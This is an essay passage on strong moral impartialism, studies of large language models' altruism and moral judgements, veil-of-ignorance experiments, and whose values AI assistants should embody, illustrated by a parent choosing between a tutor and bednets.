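GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly, according to the same paper, so a questionnaire would not reveal the ranking. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested 24 models for a similar mismatch. Each model rated its own altruism on 15 statements, then made 17 choices between a selfish option and a generous one, such as keeping $100 or donating it all. The self-ratings came to 77.5 per cent of the maximum, but the models chose the generous option only 65.6 per cent of the time.

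The 12-point gap between the two percentages means little by itself because they measure different things. Agreeing fairly strongly with statements about generosity doesn't commit anyone to giving away everything in three cases out of four. The correlation between self-ratings and generosity is more useful. It was .36, but with only 24 models the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to .66, so models with higher self-ratings were not clearly more generous.

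In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model given no instructions about its character divided money fairly evenly, giving the other player 46.4 per cent on average. But the model had no use for the money, and the game did not test whether it would favour someone close to it.

A model's judgement of a case can also differ from what it does in that case. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) cites a study by Strakhov and Claude in which 47.6 per cent of 351 paired choices by nine models reversed. The study took only one answer in each condition, and the models' responses varied somewhat at random, so some of the reversals must be due to chance. Still, reversals were common enough that a single questionnaire answer is a poor guide to a model's conduct.

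### Where the pattern could come from

Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that models could give impartial-sounding answers for different reasons. They might really be reasoning without regard to identity, or they might be averaging the views in their training text. They might be repeating the outlook of the educated institutions that write much of that text. Or the impartiality might come from post-training, a later stage in which models are taught to follow instructions and give answers the developers prefer.

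The training text must explain part of the pattern. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), models from both China and the United States answered ethical questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, and a model's country of origin made little difference. This would make sense if developers in both countries train their models on much the same text, though Chinese developers may also train theirs on American models' answers.

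But the training text is full of partiality too, and models have clearly learned about it. They predict that people will protect their relatives, and they do so themselves when they play human characters. Something leads them to set loyalty aside when they give their own answers. People may do the same, since many who would never report a brother might agree that they should.

The people who rate a model's answers, or label its training examples, could be responsible. Fraser and colleagues link Delphi's moral judgments to the online workers who labelled its examples, but they did not test this by training a second model on other people's labels. Many of the labellers came from Mechanical Turk, where workers tend to be younger and better educated than Americans in general. Mechanical Turk workers also averaged below the midpoint on impartial beneficence, so a model that copied their principles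 would not have agreed with every case. But the labellers judged particular acts, and a model could learn from their praise that helping strangers is good without learning that they consider it optional.

Some developers also train models to revise their answers according to written principles. Andric suggests that this method may explain why Anthropic's models chose relatively generously, but the differences between developers could be due to chance. Principles alone probably don't explain the Oxford scores either. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 5.82 on beneficence and its successor scored 3.15, and Google is unlikely to have changed its moral outlook that much between versions.

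Models may have learned which answers people approve of. This would explain why small models' answers favor giving generously and harming nobody. It fits the larger models less well, since their answers showed slight disagreement with the beneficence statements on average. Their training may have taught them that people prefer moderate answers to extremely altruistic ones.

None of these studies isolates one explanation from the others. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared versions of OLMo, an open model, and found that the gap between what it called right and what it predicted people would do varied with its post-training and its size. But the post-training comparison was between a version tuned to follow instructions and one tuned to reason, so it included no version without post-training. *Principled Under Pressure* concludes that post-training determines whether models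 act on their moral judgements, but that is a separate question from where those judgements come from.

Neuman recommends comparing a model before post-training with the same model after each later stage. If the early model scored high on impartial beneficence, the text it was trained on would be the most likely source. To separate the effect of raters from that of written principles, researchers would have to train copies of the early model in different ways.

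### Advice to a parent

There are several reasons to doubt that a chatbot that scores 5.8 on impartial beneficence would tell the parent to buy bednets if she asked what to do with her $5,500, even though that advice would be consistent with its score.

The parent will mention her daughter, and a model's general answers don't show how it will respond to that detail. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, models that agreed with people about the basic dilemmas did not necessarily react as people did when a relative was involved. A model may also avoid choosing. When Andric included a balanced option in a pilot study, every model picked it every time, so a model might well tell the parent to spend some of the money on tutoring and donate the rest.

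She is more likely to ask how to find a good maths tutor for $5,500. A helpful model will answer that question, however it responds to questions about kidney donation. Someone reading the exchange could conclude that the model is partialist, although nobody had asked it to weigh her daughter's interests against anyone else's.

In some of Andric's choices, the model had to advise a friend, but these set the friend's own interests against other people's rather than the friend's child against a stranger's. A better test would give many models the parent's dilemma in her own words and change only whether the girl is her daughter or a stranger's child. It would record what each model recommends and whether it rates the other choice as wrong.

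## Whether strong impartialism is parochial even by Western standards

A company could train a chatbot to tell every parent with $5,500 to spare that she ought to buy bednets. Many people would complain that it was preaching the morality of one small movement. Their complaint amounts to this argument:

1. Most people in Western publics reject strong impartialism, the view that favouring family, friends or compatriots is wrong in one's own life.
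2. Most people in effective altruism and AI safety circles accept it.
3. A value held mainly within one narrow group is parochial.
4. So strong impartialism is parochial, even by the standards of rich Western (WEIRD) societies.

"Parochial" here describes who holds the view, not its content.

### The charge and its critics

*Moral Ought*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to arguing that strong impartialism is parochial even by Western standards. Its author, who comes from a non-WEIRD society, argues that WEIRD morality deals almost entirely with welfare and justice, and that effective altruists often narrow it further, to well-being alone. The essay compares them to a restaurant that serves only sweet food because it finds that sweetness gives the most pleasure per calorie. The missing flavours include loyalty, authority and sanctity. The author says that people in many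 societies treat loyalty as a moral matter in itself, whereas WEIRD people value it only for its useful effects.

The essay argues against the belief that only welfare is good in itself, which is different from strong impartialism. A mother could think that nothing matters except welfare and still put her daughter's welfare first. But both disputes involve loyalty. If loyalty has only instrumental value, it is hard to explain why the mother owes her daughter anything when her money would do more good in Malawi.

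One forum reader found most of the proposed alternatives to welfare unconvincing, but said that some effective altruists do defend a more complex set of values. The author replied that the essay was meant to clarify how people use the word "ought" more than to argue for other values. Another reader could not think of any value unrelated to welfare and suggested that caring about welfare is simply human, but admitted that this might be a WEIRD person's view. This reader added that Western conservatives are also WEIRD by world standards. If so, American liberals and conservatives who disagree about loyalty are arguing from within the same unusual culture.

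Readers of Econlib, an economics website, discussed in 2020 whether utilitarianism is WEIRD. One observed that utilitarianism shares its universalism with Christianity and that history shows people can believe almost anything, but thought the difficulty was getting them to act on it. Another asked whether someone who believes in duties and rights couldn't also count everyone's welfare equally. A third thought that people in developed societies can worry less about relatives because they needn't fear revenge for something a cousin did, and that they might worry more again if those conditions disappeared.

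These replies count against the idea that only a utilitarian could care about everyone equally, but they give less support to strong impartialism because most Christians have never thought it wrong to favour their own children.

### Do most Westerners reject it?

Strong impartialism is very probably a minority view even among Western publics. About four in five American participants said that a grandmother should pay for her grandson's car repair instead of buying mosquito nets, whereas a strong impartialist would have to advise the opposite. When people around the world divided money between someone close and a stranger, only about a quarter split it equally every time, and most of them never had to choose between a relative and a stranger. The best evidence on the other side is that German volunteers slightly agreed, on average, that people should not favour those close to them, but the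 sample was unrepresentative and the statement combined two claims.

Westerners who reject strong impartialism, claim (c), can still accept the weaker claims that every life has equal worth (a) and that someone distributing help from a neutral position should treat people equally (b). Americans thought better of a professor who met a student she didn't know than of one who met her cousin's daughter. In a study of 22 countries, people put more trust in leaders who would send medicine wherever people needed it most. Only strong impartialism is clearly a minority view, so a critic who calls impartiality in general a parochial value goes too far.

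### Do effective altruists and AI safety researchers accept it?

Effective altruists are certainly more impartial than the public. They score higher on impartial beneficence, approve more of helping distant strangers, and show less concern for their friends and family. But that doesn't mean most of them accept claim (c). The movement's official definition doesn't require anyone to treat a daughter like a stranger, and neither do the statements that 81 per cent of one sample endorsed fairly firmly. Many members seem to hold the moderate view that they should be impartial with the money and time they have set aside for doing good and may do as they like with the rest.

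A critic who says that most AI safety researchers are strong impartialists is guessing. There is hardly any evidence on this, since AE Studio's published survey results include nothing about choosing between relatives and strangers.

### Where most strong impartialists are

Even if the critic is right about both groups, it doesn't follow that most strong impartialists belong to them, because a view can be common in a small group while most of its holders are outside it.

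By the effective altruism movement's own account, tens of thousands of people apply its ideas. Suppose there are 50,000, all Westerners and strong impartialists. The West has something like 700 million adults, so the movement would contain most of the West's strong impartialists only if fewer than about one in 14,000 other adults held the view. Nobody has measured the true share, but it would be surprising if it were that low, because about one in six American online participants agreed on average with the Oxford scale's demanding statements about helping others.

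The critic could reword the premise to call a value parochial if it *prevails* in only one narrow group. That avoids the problem of numbers and may be closer to what worries people. A group of like-minded researchers might have a say in how a company trains its chatbot, while a nun in Lyon who believes she should love every stranger as she loves her sister has none. But the complaint is then about influence, and it depends on what AI safety researchers believe, which is where the evidence is weakest.

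### Is the West the right standard?

In the Global Universalism Survey, people in 16 poor and middle-income countries divided money at least as evenly as people in Norway, the highest-ranked rich Western country. This removes a reason for the assumption behind the phrase "even by WEIRD standards", which is that impartialism should be most accepted in the West, so a view too impartial for Westerners must seem even stranger to everyone else. Dividing money fairly evenly is very different from accepting claim (c), however, and the survey doesn't show that Ethiopians or Zambians accept it.

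Strong impartialism also arose outside the West. In China, more than two thousand years ago, the followers of Mozi argued for caring about everyone without distinction. The Confucian philosopher Mengzi objected that this doctrine amounted to having no father, though he too wanted people to care about strangers. As Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Mengzi thought that love of one's parents comes naturally and that moral growth consists in extending it outwards. He urged a king to treat the young of his own family properly, and then to extend this to the young of other families. Confucians still expected love to remain strongest within the family.

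The strong impartialist has the same disagreement with the parent who pays the tutor but also gives to charity. Both sides have long had defenders outside the West.

### Minority views that spread

A small following is also weak evidence against a moral view. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, presented a written protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers, who passed it from one meeting to another without acting on it. In 1787, twelve men in London founded a society to end the slave trade, and nine of them were Quakers. An observer at the time could fairly have called abolitionism the cause of one odd sect. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 voted to end slavery in most of the empire.

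This comparison, popular with defenders of impartialism, leaves out the sects that failed. The Shakers, who broke away from the Quakers in eighteenth-century England, held that everyone should be celibate. They had several thousand members in America at their height and have almost none now. In 1787, nobody could have told from the size of the two groups which group's idea would become widely accepted.

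Strong impartialism resembles abolitionism in asking people to take the interests of distant strangers seriously, and Shakerism in asking them to give up something that most consider central to a good life. Most Britons could oppose slavery without changing how they treated their own children, while the parent with $5,500 can't accept claim (c) without changing how she treats hers. That is a reason to expect strong impartialism to spread less easily than abolitionism did, whatever its merits.

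Seeing whether people move towards the view when they think carefully about it would be a better test than counting its supporters. If they do, its small following may only show that most people have never considered it.

### Choosing from behind a veil

To make people think impartially, John Rawls asked in 1971 what rules they would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, applied this device to single moral choices in six experiments with 5,785 people.

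The experiments had two steps. In the footbridge case, half of the participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people in danger, and said whether they would selfishly want the bystander pushed. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of living, compared with one in six otherwise. They then said whether it is right to push. The other half answered only the second question. Participants who had first done the veil-of-ignorance exercise were more likely to approve of pushing.

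*How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes the same result in a hospital case, where taking one patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims. But these cases are about instrumental harm, and a person's willingness to push someone off a bridge is weak evidence of how she treats her family.

The charity experiment is more relevant. American participants chose whether to give $200 to a charity in India, where it would cure two people of blindness, or to an American charity, where it would cure one. The researchers picked one participant at random and carried out that person's decision with real money. According to *Want to be fair?* (Brancaccio and Shin, 2020), those in the veil group first heard that they had a two in three chance of being one of the Indians and a one in three chance of being the American. They then gave to the Indian charity more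 often than the others. Greene told Suttie that the method "doesn't require any warm fellow feeling for humanity", and that it is harder to widen people's sympathies than to get them through an intellectual exercise.

#### Is it the impartiality that does the work?

The veil group had to think about numbers, chances and other people's situations, any of which could have changed their answers. To check, the researchers gave 735 people a case about a self-driving car that can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Some participants imagined having an equal chance of being each of the ten people. Others imagined having a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to reason about probabilities, but those with equal chances were more likely to approve afterwards of a car that swerves.

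One weakness of that comparison is that someone who has just said she wants the car to protect its passenger may stick to this answer to be consistent. The reversed odds could then have lowered approval while the veil raised it. Huang and colleagues report that a tendency to stay near one's earlier answer doesn't explain their results overall, but this experiment alone couldn't have ruled that out.

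In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) later tested whether the veil weakens self-interest. They asked Americans, 414 in the first experiment and 1,276 in the second, whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived just before. Older participants tended to oppose this, but they tended to support it after imagining they had an equal chance of being either patient.

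#### What the veil leaves out

The parent could try the exercise herself by imagining an even chance of being her daughter or a child in Malawi who will die without a net. She would be mad not to choose the nets, because otherwise she would be risking death to avoid a year of slightly worse marks in maths.

But she reaches this answer behind the veil, where she doesn't know she is the girl's mother, so she never considers what she owes her daughter. If special obligations exist, she lacks a fact she needs, like a judge deciding a debt without knowing who signed the contract. Someone who already thinks her relationship to the girl makes no difference won't think any relevant fact is missing.

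The veil of ignorance is better at correcting biases that people would disown than ones they would defend. Most of the older participants would probably be embarrassed to say that old patients deserve ventilators because they are old themselves, whereas a parent isn't embarrassed to say that she is paying for a girl's tutor because the girl is her daughter.

No participant in these experiments had a relative among the people affected. In the charity case, the Americans were choosing between two sets of strangers, and the veil made them less inclined to favour the one from their own country. This is some evidence that people favour compatriots less on reflection. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, go further and argue that their findings support consequentialism. The findings are not enough to support that conclusion, because the exercise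 gives participants an equal chance of being each person affected and so builds in the equality that opponents of consequentialism want to qualify.

### Can arguments make people give?

Schwitzgebel has tested a more ordinary kind of reflection, reading an argument. With Christopher McVey and Joshua May, he gave people a philosophical case for giving to charity, a moving story about a child whom charity had helped, or a passage from a school physics textbook. Participants could then donate part of a possible $10 bonus. *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (Schwitzgebel 2022) reports that the stories raised donations but the arguments did not.

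He wondered whether the arguments had just been bad. So he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for charity, for a fairly dry argument that would work. About a hundred people entered. According to his account in Nautilus, about 2,500 participants tested the 20 most promising entries, and a second group then tested the best five, with about 335 people reading each one and 471 reading the physics text.

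| What people read | Average gift out of $10 |
|---|---|
| Physics text | $2.58 |
| Least effective of the five arguments | $3.32 |
| Most effective of the five arguments | $3.98 |

The five finalists were tested on new participants, so their success can't be explained by luck in the first round. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, also found that an argument could raise donations. Their argument combined Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond with an evolutionary explanation of why people favour victims nearby. It did about as well as an emotional appeal with a picture of a needy child. The early failures therefore probably had more to do with the particular arguments used than with people's resistance to argument.

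#### What the winning arguments ask

In their winning entry, Singer and Matthew Lindauer say that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They argue that the suffering of a poor child abroad has to count for more than a thousandth as much as our own child's, and conclude that it is good to give.

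The figure of a thousandth comes from dividing $25 by $25,000. A reader could therefore accept every step of the argument while counting her own child 900 times as much as a stranger's. She could also regard the gift as optional, since the conclusion is only that giving is good, not that it is required. Perhaps the argument worked because people could accept it without becoming impartial. They gave an extra $1.40 and still kept about $6 of the $10.

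The best entry in a later round of 90 arguments is more ambitious. It includes the claims that most people agree all lives have equal moral worth and that evolution has left us with a bias towards those nearby, but it concludes only that readers should give "at least some" of their spare money. It also includes the claim that a $5 mosquito net can save a life. That is possible for a single net, but the usual estimate is around $5,500 for each life saved, over a thousand times as much. Some readers may have given because they thought saving a life cost far less than it does, which wouldn't tell us much about what they would do if they knew the facts.

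The same round gives a contrary result on the veil of ignorance. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues had marked in advance which of the 90 arguments used the veil or asked readers to imagine themselves in someone else's place. The eight that did so brought in $3.29 on average, compared with $3.43 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading about such an exercise may have less effect than working through it, as participants did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

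Six arguments that began with concern for someone close and extended it to people further away, as Mengzi recommended, did better, at $3.86 against $3.38. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, the most effective way to get people to help strangers may be to start from their love for their own children. Charities could use that approach, but it would not help anyone trying to persuade people that this love should make no difference to whom they help.

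### What years of study do

Participants in these experiments thought about the question for a few minutes. If careful reflection led to impartialism, we would expect it to be common among professional philosophers, who have thought about the question for years.

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, about 23 per cent of those invited. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards each main family of moral theory. Respondents could choose more than one family, and the last column counts those who chose only that one.

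| Theory | Accept or lean towards | Only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics, which centres on good character | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology, which centres on duties and rights | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

About three in ten philosophers favour consequentialism, the theory most closely tied to strong impartialism. That share may well be higher than in the general public, since only about 1 in 20 American online participants averaged 5 or more across the Oxford scale. But philosophers have not converged on consequentialism, even though most have studied the arguments for it.

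The survey is an imperfect guide to impartialism. Some consequentialists defend rules that let parents favour their children, and some deontologists think we owe strangers far more than we give. The survey did not include a question on whether it is wrong to put one's own family first. Its respondents were fairly conventional about the footbridge case, in which 22 per cent said one ought to push and 56 per cent said one ought not to, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

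Studying philosophy may also have little to do with what philosophers believe, because they may bring their moral views with them when they enter the field. Following the same people over time is a fairer test. Philosophers who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys moved slightly away from consequentialism, which lost 4.0 points relative to the average for the three theories, while virtue ethics gained 4.4. However, people who answer both surveys may be unusual.

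Studying ethics doesn't seem to change how people live. Schwitzgebel's reviews found that ethics professors behave about as well as other professors on a wide range of measures. A philosopher could be convinced by Singer and still pay for her own daughter's tutor.

The reply that the public would become impartial on reflection therefore has some support for choices between foreigners and compatriots, but very little for choices involving people's own children. Reflection does seem to make people give more, but none of the experiments tested whether it would make them think that favouring a daughter is wrong.

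### Whose values should an AI system have?

If strong impartialism is a minority view, a company that built it into a chatbot would impose it on millions of users. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, raise this problem for moral theories in general. A theory may have little support beyond its adherents, so simply encoding the one developers like best is undesirable. Copying the public's intuitions isn't safe either, since these conflict with one another and may contain prejudices.

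Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind who co-wrote the paper, had proposed a way round this in 2020. Since people will go on disagreeing about morality, he looked for a fair way to choose principles for AI that people with different values could accept. He suggested, among other options, having people choose the principles from behind the veil of ignorance.

Weidinger and colleagues tested this in five studies with 2,508 people. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three other players, who were actually computer programs. Some players had much richer fields than others. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow: help the players with the poorest fields, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Half the participants knew which field they would have, and the others did not.

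In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field more often chose to help the worst-off than people who did. In the second study, with 890 people, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. In the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", there was no clear effect.

Weidinger and colleagues also moved players to new fields and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Among players who had gained from helping the worst-off and would now lose by it, 66 per cent of those who had chosen from behind the veil kept the same principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. This may be because the veil produces more lasting convictions. But many of the players who had known they would be poor presumably chose to help the poor because it benefited them, which would also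 explain why they changed their minds once it no longer did.

These results complicate the claim that the veil leads people to favour the greater good. In Huang and colleagues' cases, people behind the veil wanted to save the largest number. In the tree game, more of them gave up a larger total harvest to help those who had least. Both choices are impartial, because neither depends on who the people are, but a utilitarian would approve only of the first. A company that used the veil to choose its AI's principles might therefore end up with principles that aren't utilitarian.

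#### Would a fair choice protect the parent?

Gabriel's method may not leave parents free to favour their children, though a critic of impartialism might expect it to, since most people want that freedom. Suppose people behind the veil must choose between two rules for AI assistants. Under one, an assistant helps each user with her own projects, including a search for a maths tutor. Under the other, it presses every user with money to spare to send it where it will do the most good. Someone who might turn out to be a child at risk of malaria has a strong reason to choose the second rule.

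She also has reasons to choose the first rule. She might turn out to be a parent, and she knows that parents care about their children more than almost anything else. She may also expect people to stop using an assistant that argues with them about their savings, in which case the second rule wouldn't lead people to buy many nets. Her choice will depend on how likely she is to be poor and how much she knows about human nature, and whoever designs the exercise decides both.

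Still, Gabriel's method doesn't depend on strong impartialism. It requires impartiality when people choose rules for everyone, which is claim (b), and most Westerners seem to accept that. So the charge of parochialism is much weaker against the method than against a developer who starts from claim (c).

#### What humanity would want

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more ambitious proposal in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He suggested that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. One aim was to stop programmers from imposing their own morality on everyone else.

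Asking what people would think after learning more would give a minority view a fair chance. An AI built to follow majority opinion in 1750 would have defended slavery, while one that used this method might have sided with the Quakers who opposed it. A strong impartialist can hope that reflection would favor her view too, but the evidence gives her little reason to count on it. Philosophers who know the arguments well remain divided, and people's answers depend on how they reflect. Someone who reasons from behind a veil of ignorance may reach a quite different conclusion from someone who starts, like Mengzi, with love for her family. An AI would have to make a moral choice about which kind of reflection counts.

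If it acted only where people's considered wishes agree, it would probably leave out claim (c). It would also have no mandate to stop strong impartialists from living by their own view.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* offers an alternative to Yudkowsky's proposal, defining human values by what evolution has made people care about. Love of one's own children would then be about as secure as any value could be. But other philosophers use evolution to cast doubt on our values. They argue that if we favour our relatives because doing so spread our ancestors' genes, the feeling is no guide to what is right. Dale and Saad (2024) examine what such arguments mean for AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

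Impartialists should be careful about dismissing a mother's love for her child because it evolved. Sympathy for a drowning stranger and the dislike of pain also have evolutionary histories, so anyone who makes this argument needs to explain why the stranger's suffering should still move us.

A developer doesn't have to settle any of this to handle the parent's case. If the parent asks for a good maths tutor, the assistant can find her one, and if she asks how else she might spend $5,500, it can tell her about bednets. When she uses the same assistant in her job at the health ministry to decide which districts get nets first, it should ignore where her cousin lives.
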